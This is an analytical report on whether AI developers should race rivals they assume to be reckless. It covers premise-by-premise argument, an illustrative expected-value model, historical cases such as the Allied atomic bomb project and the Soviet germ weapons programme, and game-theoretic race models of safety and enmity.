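# Assuming rival AI developers are reckless or malevolent: when it changes the best policy

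## What it means to assume a reckless rival

Several companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Some of their leaders think the result could be a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that destroys what every party values, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the researcher Katja Grace recounted that year in her Time article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. Their companies kept building AI, and the usual justification is that someone less careful will build it anyway, so careful developers had better build it first.

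The argument for building AI before a worse developer does is older than the systems it is now used to defend. In May 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If so, Altman thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is the first in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails from the two men's court case and OpenAI's own posts. Anthropic makes a more general version of the argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company calls its own existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We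 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that one danger of not building is that AI ends up in the hands of authoritarian powers, though the same essay calls for a coordinated slowdown. The feared rival has changed from Google to less careful companies and then to governments, but the reasoning has hardly changed.

### The argument, premise by premise

Remmelt (2026), in *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?*, lays the argument out as eight premises for a policy that an AI company's chief executive has promised to approve. In paraphrase:

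1. Developers can keep scaling AI up. It offers benefits and power to those who wield it, and it could become unsafe for all of humanity.
2. Some developers, the "bad guys", scale up for temporary benefits or strategic advantage even if everyone dies as a result.
3. Others, the "good guys", develop AI with the aim of keeping humanity safe.
4. If the good guys pause because AI is becoming less safe, the bad guys will want to carry on regardless.
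5. A developer that falls behind loses the power to make the most advanced AI safer.
6. A developer that stays ahead can try to build and distribute a safer version than the bad guys would.
7. The bad guys will learn from the leader and catch up sooner than they otherwise would have.
8. If anyone ever builds an existentially unsafe version, everyone dies.

Remmelt then asks what policy the reader would write, and leaves it there.

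The fourth premise is close to what this report calls the *reckless-rival assumption*, that rivals will keep building no matter what the careful developer does. (The *careful developer* is the one whose decision this report analyzes, and it gives catastrophe great weight.) The premise is weaker because Remmelt writes only that the bad guys will *want* to keep scaling. For the argument to work, they must also have the money, chips and talent to do so without a leader to copy, and premise 7 is a reason to doubt that they would progress as fast.

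A developer could accept premise 4 and still see no reason to race. Premises 5 and 6 supply a reason, since they describe the benefits of a lead. Premises 7 and 8 count against racing. If the leader's work speeds up everyone behind it, racing brings forward the system it was meant to forestall. Under premise 8, it also makes no difference who finishes first. A safe system doesn't protect anyone from a later unsafe one, unless the first developer can use its lead to stop the second developer or make later systems harmless. Short versions of the argument usually leave out this step, which is a large one because it means that somebody ends up policing everyone else's AI.

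Premise 6 is also only comparative. A developer's AI could be safer than its rival's and still be nowhere near safe enough. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes an extreme version of this argument. It says that no present-day developer has more than a negligible chance of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend, so it does not matter whether good or bad people build it. The conclusion follows if that estimate is right, but a reader who gives a careful company even odds of success can reject it. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, makes the weaker claim that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. That already undermines the idea that the world would be safe if one of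 them won.

### Who the "bad guys" are

Premises 2 and 4 can be combined only if everyone who would keep building also doesn't mind if everyone dies, and there is no reason to expect that. Here, a *reckless rival* is a developer that keeps building, for whatever reason, at a level of risk others would refuse. The reason greatly affects what anyone can do about it.

An *indifferent rival* gives catastrophe no weight, or counts it as no worse than losing. Evidence of danger does not change its behavior, because danger played no part in its decisions. It keeps an agreement only while breaking it would leave it worse off, so threats to its money or power can work. Such a rival need not be malicious. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that a company cannot pay out more than it has, which gives it a reason to neglect disasters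 that would cost far more.

A *sceptical rival* would care about catastrophe but believes the risk is small. Evidence could change its behaviour completely, but it would see an agreement to slow down as a sacrifice with no benefit, and a threat as a competitor's trick. People can hold this view honestly, because outsiders and developers alike find it very hard to measure how dangerous a system is. Askell and colleagues expect a company that is overconfident about its own system to invest too little in precautions.

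A *pressured rival* fears catastrophe and would stop if others did, but races because they do not. It already believes the evidence of danger, so more evidence achieves little. An agreement it can verify gives it a way to stop, while threats add to the fear that makes it race. *Malevolent actors* are people or groups that want harm or have strongly elevated sadistic, psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian traits. Proof of danger may attract them, their promises are unreliable, and threats deter them only by putting at risk something they would hate to lose.

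Scholars of international relations draw a similar distinction between greedy and insecure states. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages, showing resolve and weakening the adversary. The same measures can backfire against a state that arms because it feels insecure, since each step one side takes for its own safety leaves the other feeling less safe. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish between such spirals that feed on misperception of the other side and those that come from real competition for security. Better information could end a race between developers who misjudge each other, but it would not be enough if they feared each other with good reason.

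The leading companies' own words mostly suggest that they are the pressured kind. At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," Hassabis answered. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

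This is decent evidence, though some of it is weaker. Hassabis's answer committed him to nothing, because the condition in the question did not hold. The employees are a self-selected group, and most of them do not set company policy, but they did ask for mechanisms that could restrain their own employers. Bengio is unimpressed by the executives' professions of concern because he thinks they have repeatedly spoken of the risk and done too little about it. A rival acting under pressure and one who professes concern but is indifferent to the risk can look the same until someone offers them a workable agreement.

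Bengio also reports that each American company thinks it must get there before the others because it alone would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, and each of the others is wrong about itself or at least one rival. Yet if each company acts on this belief, it gives the others another reason to hold it. Askell and colleagues model companies as driven purely by profit to study the worst case, but they warn that treating companies this way can be similarly self-fulfilling.

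### Pausing against racing, in numbers

The comparison below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It scores each outcome from the careful developer's point of view, with catastrophe at 0 and that developer's own success at 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | value of nobody building | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *v* | value of the rival's success | 0.5 | 0.9 |
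| *b* | chance that the rival builds if the careful developer pauses | varies | 1 |
| *d* | risk of catastrophe if the rival builds without a race | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *d′* | risk of catastrophe if the rival wins a race | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| *c* | risk of catastrophe if the careful developer wins a race | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| *w* | chance that the careful developer wins a race | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each option is worth the sum of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

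- Pausing: *b*(1 − *d*)*v* + (1 − *b*)*n*
- Racing: *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d′*)*v*

In the first case, racing is worth 0.60, with 0.48 from the chance of winning and 0.12 from the chance that the rival wins and all goes well. If the rival is certain to build, pausing is worth only 0.35, so the careful developer should race. If the rival has just a 20% chance of building, pausing is worth 0.79, and racing is a bad mistake. Racing is the better choice only when that chance is above about 55%. The best policy here depends on whether the rival is assumed to be reckless, so a developer who assumes it out of habit could lose a good deal of value.

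In the second case, the rival's success is nearly as good as the careful developer's own, and racing makes both sides hastier. Even if we make the most pessimistic assumption about what the rival will do, which is that it is certain to build, pausing is worth more to the careful developer (0.63) than racing (0.57).

A little algebra shows why. When *b* is 1, racing beats pausing only if

*w*[(1 − *c*) − (1 − *d*)*v*] > (1 − *w*)(*d′* − *d*)*v*.

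The left side is the chance of winning times how much better that win would be than letting the rival build unhurried. The right side is the chance of losing times the damage done by hurrying the rival. In the first case, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.02. In the second, they are 0.012 and 0.072. So a reckless rival is not enough to justify a race. Winning must also be safer or better, by more than the risk that racing adds.

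Both changes between the two cases are needed to make racing the worse policy. If only *v* rises to 0.9, racing still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.63. If only the two racing risks rise, it also scores higher, 0.49 to 0.35. With the higher risks, racing becomes the worse policy once the rival's success is worth more than 0.78. People who argue about whether a foreign government or a competing company "would build it anyway" are often arguing about *b* when they really disagree about *v*.

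The kinds of rival affect this comparison differently. An indifferent rival keeps *b* near 1 unless someone makes building expensive. A sceptical rival also starts there, but evidence can lower *b*. For malevolent actors, *v* may fall below zero, since some futures are worse than extinction. For a pressured rival, *b* depends on the kind of pause. *Unilateral restraint* means slowing or stopping without any agreement that others will do the same. It may leave *b* high, because Hassabis's answer was about a world in which all the others were willing, which one company's pause does not create. A *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer equally, could bring *b* close to zero without changing who runs the companies.

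Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with a simple arms race. Weapons cost one unit, and a side with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. If the other side builds weapons, a side loses 1 by building too and 10 by abstaining. If the other side abstains, it gains 9 by building and nothing by abstaining. Each side therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both pay for weapons and neither gains anything.

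Grace then changes one rule, so that any building destroys everything. A player facing a builder has already lost the ten units and would only lose one more by building, so a rival's racing is no longer a reason to race. If the chance of destruction is instead one half, each side does best to copy the other. An equilibrium can also be one that every participant dislikes. Askell and colleagues mention a winner who considers its own system worse than no system, but who built it because a rival's would have been worse still. The first case above is similar when the rival is certain to build, because racing beats pausing but yields only 0.60, well short of the 0.9 that both could have had if nobody built.

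Restraint also has a benefit that the comparison leaves out, since a developer that stops racing can do safety work that others may use. Grace built a spreadsheet model that includes this benefit and tried it on a situation that seems to favour racing. Unaligned AI brings only a 7% chance of doom, plus another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival invests only in capabilities and is more likely to do something foolish if it wins. Full investment in safety cuts the careful side's chance of being first from 50% to zero. That is still its best choice in the model, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a victory by a partly safe rival is better than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace thinks the models are probably not very good and claims only that the answer is sensitive to many plausible inputs. The 50% carry-over is optimistic if the rival is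 a sceptic who sees no use for the research.

The comparison may make pausing look better or worse than it should, because it treats catastrophe as a single chance event at the end of development. Askell and colleagues raise the possibility of a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead and nobody ever wins outright. The natural measure of danger is then a *hazard*, the rate per unit of time at catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A constant hazard of 1% a year leaves about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years and about a 37% chance of avoiding it for a hundred. If a reckless rival keeps dangerous systems running during a pause, every extra year of waiting adds risk, and the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly rate by enough to outweigh the longer exposure.

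## The German atomic bomb and the Soviet germ weapons programme

Whether pausing beats racing often depends on the chance that the rival will build anyway, and governments have had to guess at that chance before. In the Second World War, American and British scientists set out to build an atomic bomb largely because they mistakenly thought Germany was building one. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and within a few years the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them while secretly expanding its own programme, so fear of the rival would have been correct in that case. It doesn't follow that the Americans should have held back in 1942 or kept their germ weapons in 1969.

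### The race with Germany

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in the winter of 1938–39, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Many of the physicists who pressed Britain and the United States to respond were refugees from Hitler. In early 1940, two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in Britain that a bomb might need only a pound or two of the rare isotope uranium-235. They argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply was to threaten to use a similar one, so Britain should start work on a bomb at once even if it never meant to attack with it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts Frisch's later explanation that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German had very probably had it too.

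Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German project. He assumed the Germans had the same knowledge as the Americans and had acted on it. His conclusion also favoured a bigger budget for his own work. Wellerstein still thinks the fear was sincere, and arguably justified up to that point, because the two countries had started from similar positions.

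In late 1941 the German invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and the German army's weapons office wanted research that would produce results soon. It decided that uranium work could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, the German authorities then gave up the idea. The uranium research continued. Heisenberg had argued that Germany must keep it going because the Americans were probably doing the same, and the historian Mark Walker notes that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, supported him.

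Germany and the United States each used the other to justify its work, but on very different scales. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, although people often assume that it had one that failed. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes how the two countries moved in opposite directions in the same few months. The Germans judged a bomb too hard to finish during the war, while the Americans judged that it could decide a long war.

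The original decision to race for the bomb was still defensible. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940, though with only a small chance of success. Ord considers the race a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only one with the bomb. I find that hard to dispute for 1942, because when a rival's victory would be that bad, even a modest chance that he is building the bomb justifies a large effort. The race is harder to defend for 1944.

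### Why the work went on

The British had better sources inside Germany than the Americans, among them Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher. They found it suspiciously easy to follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. A 1994 account from the Federation of American Scientists dates that conclusion to the summer. According to the same account, when Michael Perrin, who advised British intelligence on nuclear matters, told General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

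In a January 1944 memo to the British field marshal John Dill, Groves agreed that a German weapon was unlikely. But he would not disregard the danger until he had explanations for the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material and for German scientists' early interest in the problem. His caution was reasonable, but hardly any evidence short of occupying Germany could have satisfied him, so the estimate of what the Germans were doing no longer affected what the Americans did.

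Other officials were changing their account of the race. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race to them in the past tense. The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 around the same time.

Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers, confirmed this. Its members followed the advancing troops through Europe and seized papers, laboratories and eventually the German physicists. In late November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. He had read captured documents, inspected laboratories, interviewed scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. Groves seems not to have accepted the conclusion until the following spring, when the Allies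 held the remaining people and material.

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos. A Polish physicist on the British team, he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In his *Rotblat Account*, taken from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Seeing how long the Americans needed, even with all their resources, Rotblat also concluded that the Germans had never been likely to build a bomb first. When it became clear that Germany had abandoned the attempt, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

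Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they were staying because they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Rotblat was writing forty years later and had a point to make, but the pattern is believable. None of these reasons depended on Germany, so news about Germany could not change them. The assumption of a reckless rival got the project its money and people, but by the time that assumption proved false, there were other reasons to continue.

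The race also helped another rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies took thousands of pages from the American and British programmes. By the usual estimates, this saved the Soviets one to two years. Ord adds that signs of American work slightly sped up the Germans. Einstein, who had signed the letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would not succeed.

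### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb, which would produce heat never before seen on Earth, could start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. That fusion might release enough energy to spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead Los Alamos, took the question to Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

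Such a fire spreads only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. But according to Physics Today, the physicists could not strictly rule it out before the first test, in July 1945, because nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse.

Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller report in 1946. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, namely that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would lead to fusion and that each fusion would release the maximum energy. Even so, energy losses were at least 1.6 times the gains, and the ratio was that low only at billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb could make a large enough volume of air. The 2026 post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* goes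 through the calculation in reply to an OpenAI researcher, who had signed the July statement on slowing AI and compared today's race to physicists testing a bomb they thought might ignite the air. That comparison is unfair to the physicists, although they did allow for a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way and asked for further work.

In a magazine interview with Compton published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

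There is good reason to doubt that any such calculation existed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no basis for deriving a probability in the 1946 report. He asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was not a matter of probabilities, and he called the idea nonsense in a 1991 interview reproduced in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). In a comment printed there, Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down how much worry had remained in 1945.

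Kent nonetheless thinks that Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck, and that Compton therefore regarded a risk of that size as about the most he could accept. The inference is plausible but not strong, since people leave magazine articles uncorrected for many reasons and Compton died three years later. If it is right, Compton had moved some way from his view that Nazi rule was preferable to any such risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

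The more likely source of danger was a mistake in the reasoning. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which opens with this story, points out that what mattered was the chance that the scientists had chosen the wrong physical model. Ord gives an example of such a mistake. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing, and the bomb exploded with three times the power they had predicted. That is sobering, but the Bravo figure was a best estimate, with no reason to err on the safe side, while the ignition report relied on a series of pessimistic assumptions. Ord also objects to the process, because a handful of scientists, working in secret for one side in a war, checked their own conclusion on behalf of everyone alive, and this objection seems to me the stronger one.

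### Was Hitler indifferent to catastrophe?

German physicists had a similar worry, that a fission reaction might not stop. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg could not assure him that scientists could control it, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth under his rule turning into a glowing star. Hitler also joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but said he would certainly not live to see it.

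If Speer's account is true, even a rival as feared as Nazi Germany was not wholly indifferent to catastrophe, at least in 1942. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because Speer is the only witness and he wrote long afterwards, with a reputation to repair. He also doesn't say that the danger decided German policy. By his account, Hitler already saw little value in nuclear physics, and time and cost alone are enough to explain the German decisions.

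Hitler disliked the idea of losing an Earth that he expected to rule. But in March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, bridges and railways. A leader who expects to win has a lot to lose from a catastrophe, but if he later faces defeat, he may think a catastrophe is no worse than what is coming anyway. A rival's indifference to catastrophe can therefore depend on how the race is going, and pushing him towards defeat may produce the indifference that everyone feared at the start.

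If the calculation had shown that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the Americans would have had strong reason to share it with Germany. A German bomb would also have killed everyone, and even a rival who wanted to rule the world would have wanted to know that.

### A rival that did cheat

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. This restraint was unilateral, as he did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention then set a common rule against developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The treaty provided for no inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could complain only to the United Nations Security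 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders then enlarged their programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business, alongside their existing military laboratories. Their scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus, and bred antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy chief, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which he said could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax within months of an order to mobilize. These are one defector's figures and may be too high, but American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in 1995 found a plant built for production on an enormous scale.

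The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and when the US government voiced its suspicions the following year, some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to renounce germ weapons. In 1992 Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk to work out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died farther out along the same line.

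By then insiders had disclosed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the system, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

### Whether restraint was still the better policy

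I think Nixon's 1969 decision to give up germ weapons would have been sound even if he had known that the Soviets would cheat. His advisers regarded the weapons as slow, dependent on the weather and hard to aim. Protection against an enemy's germs comes from vaccines, masks and early detection, all of which the treaty permits, not from a germ arsenal. Nixon had no intention of using germ weapons, even in retaliation. He told his speechwriter William Safire that if anybody used germs on the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons.

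Restraint also had its own benefit. Germ weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a rich country with a nuclear arsenal had little to gain from showing others how well germ weapons worked.

The case against Nixon's decision is stronger than this suggests. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, so the weapons were more capable than some of their critics believed. Alibek described Soviet plans to load smallpox and plague onto long-range missiles for use in an all-out war. In such a war, the threat of nuclear retaliation would do little to deter a government that had already suffered it. The treaty may also have made things worse by giving Soviet planners the prospect of a monopoly, while the West relaxed and let its expertise decline.

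The United States also had no germ weapons to trade away in negotiations with the Soviet Union. When the two countries agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range nuclear missiles, with inspections, the United States had already deployed missiles of its own that it could give up in exchange.

I find the bargaining argument the most troubling of these, but it works only if the Soviet Union would have accepted inspectors in the 1970s, and nothing suggests that it would. Until it did, a continuing American programme would have meant more laboratories that could leak and more trained people who could spread the knowledge, and it would have given the Soviet Union another reason to expand. The loss of expertise did matter, but the remedy was to spend more on defence. An American stockpile could not have prevented an accident worse than Sverdlovsk.

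Restraint was the better policy mainly because germ weapons were not decisive and nuclear weapons already deterred their use. Someone who expects advanced AI to give its first owner lasting control over everyone else can accept this and still want to race.

### What each side could have known

The Americans could have learned much more about Germany's bomb project, and sooner. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that the British had an informant at the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for German reactor experiments. By the summer of 1942, the informant had told them that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, one of them a research institute. That proves little, since bomb projects start in laboratories too, but it was a lead worth following up. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the project they feared most,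 when they went to such trouble to sabotage its heavy water. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, about a year after the all-out effort began.

By the end of the war the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using close to 1% of US electricity. Germany could hardly have hidden anything similar from Allied aircraft and agents. A smaller plutonium project would have been harder to spot, so there was reason to keep looking, but by 1944 Groves should have given more weight to each month without a sighting. It would have helped to decide in 1942, before so many people had a stake in the answer, what evidence would show that there was no race.

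Germ weapons are much harder to find from outside. A factory that makes vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that makes anthrax, and a satellite photograph doesn't show what is in the tanks. Yet within weeks of the Sverdlovsk accident, there was evidence in the wind records and in where the victims had been. Outside investigators could have examined it in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in.

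The Soviets misjudged the Americans too. Many people in their programme believed Nixon's renunciation was a fraud. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later wrote that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Alibek said he believed in that programme until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites with a Soviet delegation and found that the weapons work had stopped long before.

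## Two models in which hostility or one reckless player lowers everyone's safety

Economists and philosophers have modeled AI races in which developers fear both a catastrophe and a rival's victory, as many of the physicists who raced Germany for the bomb did. In one model, every team fears disaster but still cuts its own safety because it dreads a rival's success. In another, a single player who badly wants to win leads all the others to take as much risk as it does.

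### Dreading a rival's victory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* from 0 to 1. Precautions slow the work, so a team's *score* is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The other teams never build an AI, so their safety levels don't affect the risk.

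A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier comparison of pausing and racing, the value of the rival's success was *v*, so *e* = 1 − *v*.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by making up the whole gap in skipped precautions, which means going just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So it overtakes if

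*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. With a gap of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Second team's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 |

For every team in the table, no outcome is worse than disaster. In the middle row, each team considers disaster twice as bad as losing, yet the chance of disaster is still 40%. These teams are pressured rivals, and they would all be better off if they could agree to be careful. The teams in the top row fit the definition of an indifferent rival because they consider disaster no worse than losing, though they would much rather win safely.

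Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In this version of the race, the extra hatred would make no difference, because a second team with an enmity of 1 has already dropped all its precautions. A team that hated its rival that much might turn to sabotage, but the model doesn't include that option.

Every team in the model also has the same enmity. If the two leading teams have different enmities, the derivation above still works, with *e* as the second team's enmity. A leader that doesn't mind losing at all will still run a 70% risk if the team behind it has an enmity of 1.

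That leader may do better if it can irrevocably commit in advance to a safety level of 1. The second team can then win with a safety level just under 0.7 and has no reason to go lower, so the risk falls from 70% to about 30%. The leader gets 0.7 × (1 − its own enmity) instead of the 0.3 it would get from racing, so it gains if its enmity is below about 0.57. Unilateral restraint can therefore be the better policy even against a rival that considers losing as bad as catastrophe.

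The commitment has to be binding, though. Once the second team has settled on 0.7, the leader could cut its own safety slightly and win with almost no risk. The second team would anticipate this and cut its safety further, which would bring both back to the dangerous equilibrium.

### Making defeat less frightening

Lower enmity always makes the race safer in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects.

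Sharing the winnings is a more mechanical way to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Let *τ* be the share the winner gives away, and *g* be how bad companies consider the causes that receive the money, as a fraction of how bad they consider a disaster. Enmity is then in effect multiplied by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τg*). For example, if the winner gives away half and *g* is 0.2, an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.56. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.54.

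Because such a promise can calm the race, companies gain most from signing it when the race is most dangerous. The promise would take effect only if all of them signed, so no company would have to go first. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall that large might have the power to escape its obligations.

The clause also assumes that the winner can divide the prize. That is plausible if companies mostly fear losing money. But a government that fears a rival's military dominance is unlikely to be much reassured by the rival's promise to give half its profits to charity.

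### What the teams know about each other

A race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The average risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

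A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's thinks it has an even chance of winning anyway, so by cutting safety it may well spoil a victory it would have had. A team that knows it is weak has less chance of winning to spoil, so it takes more risk, but it usually loses, and then its recklessness does no harm. When everything is public, the danger comes from close races. A strong leader with a strong rival just behind has to cut safety, whereas it would have felt secure if it had known only its own strength.

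The ranking of the private and public cases can change. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities go no higher than 0.5, so that skipping precautions matters more than skill, the risk is 50% under complete ignorance, 78% in the private case and 67% in the public case. Complete ignorance is still the safest, but it is hard to see how anyone could arrange it. "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers in 2013 as close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies that publish their models' test scores are much closer to the public case.

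Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. In their model of two states, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, and a number called *decisiveness* determines by how much. They find that information about a rival has two opposing effects, since states that discover they are far apart may compete less hard, while states that discover they are close may cut corners on safety.

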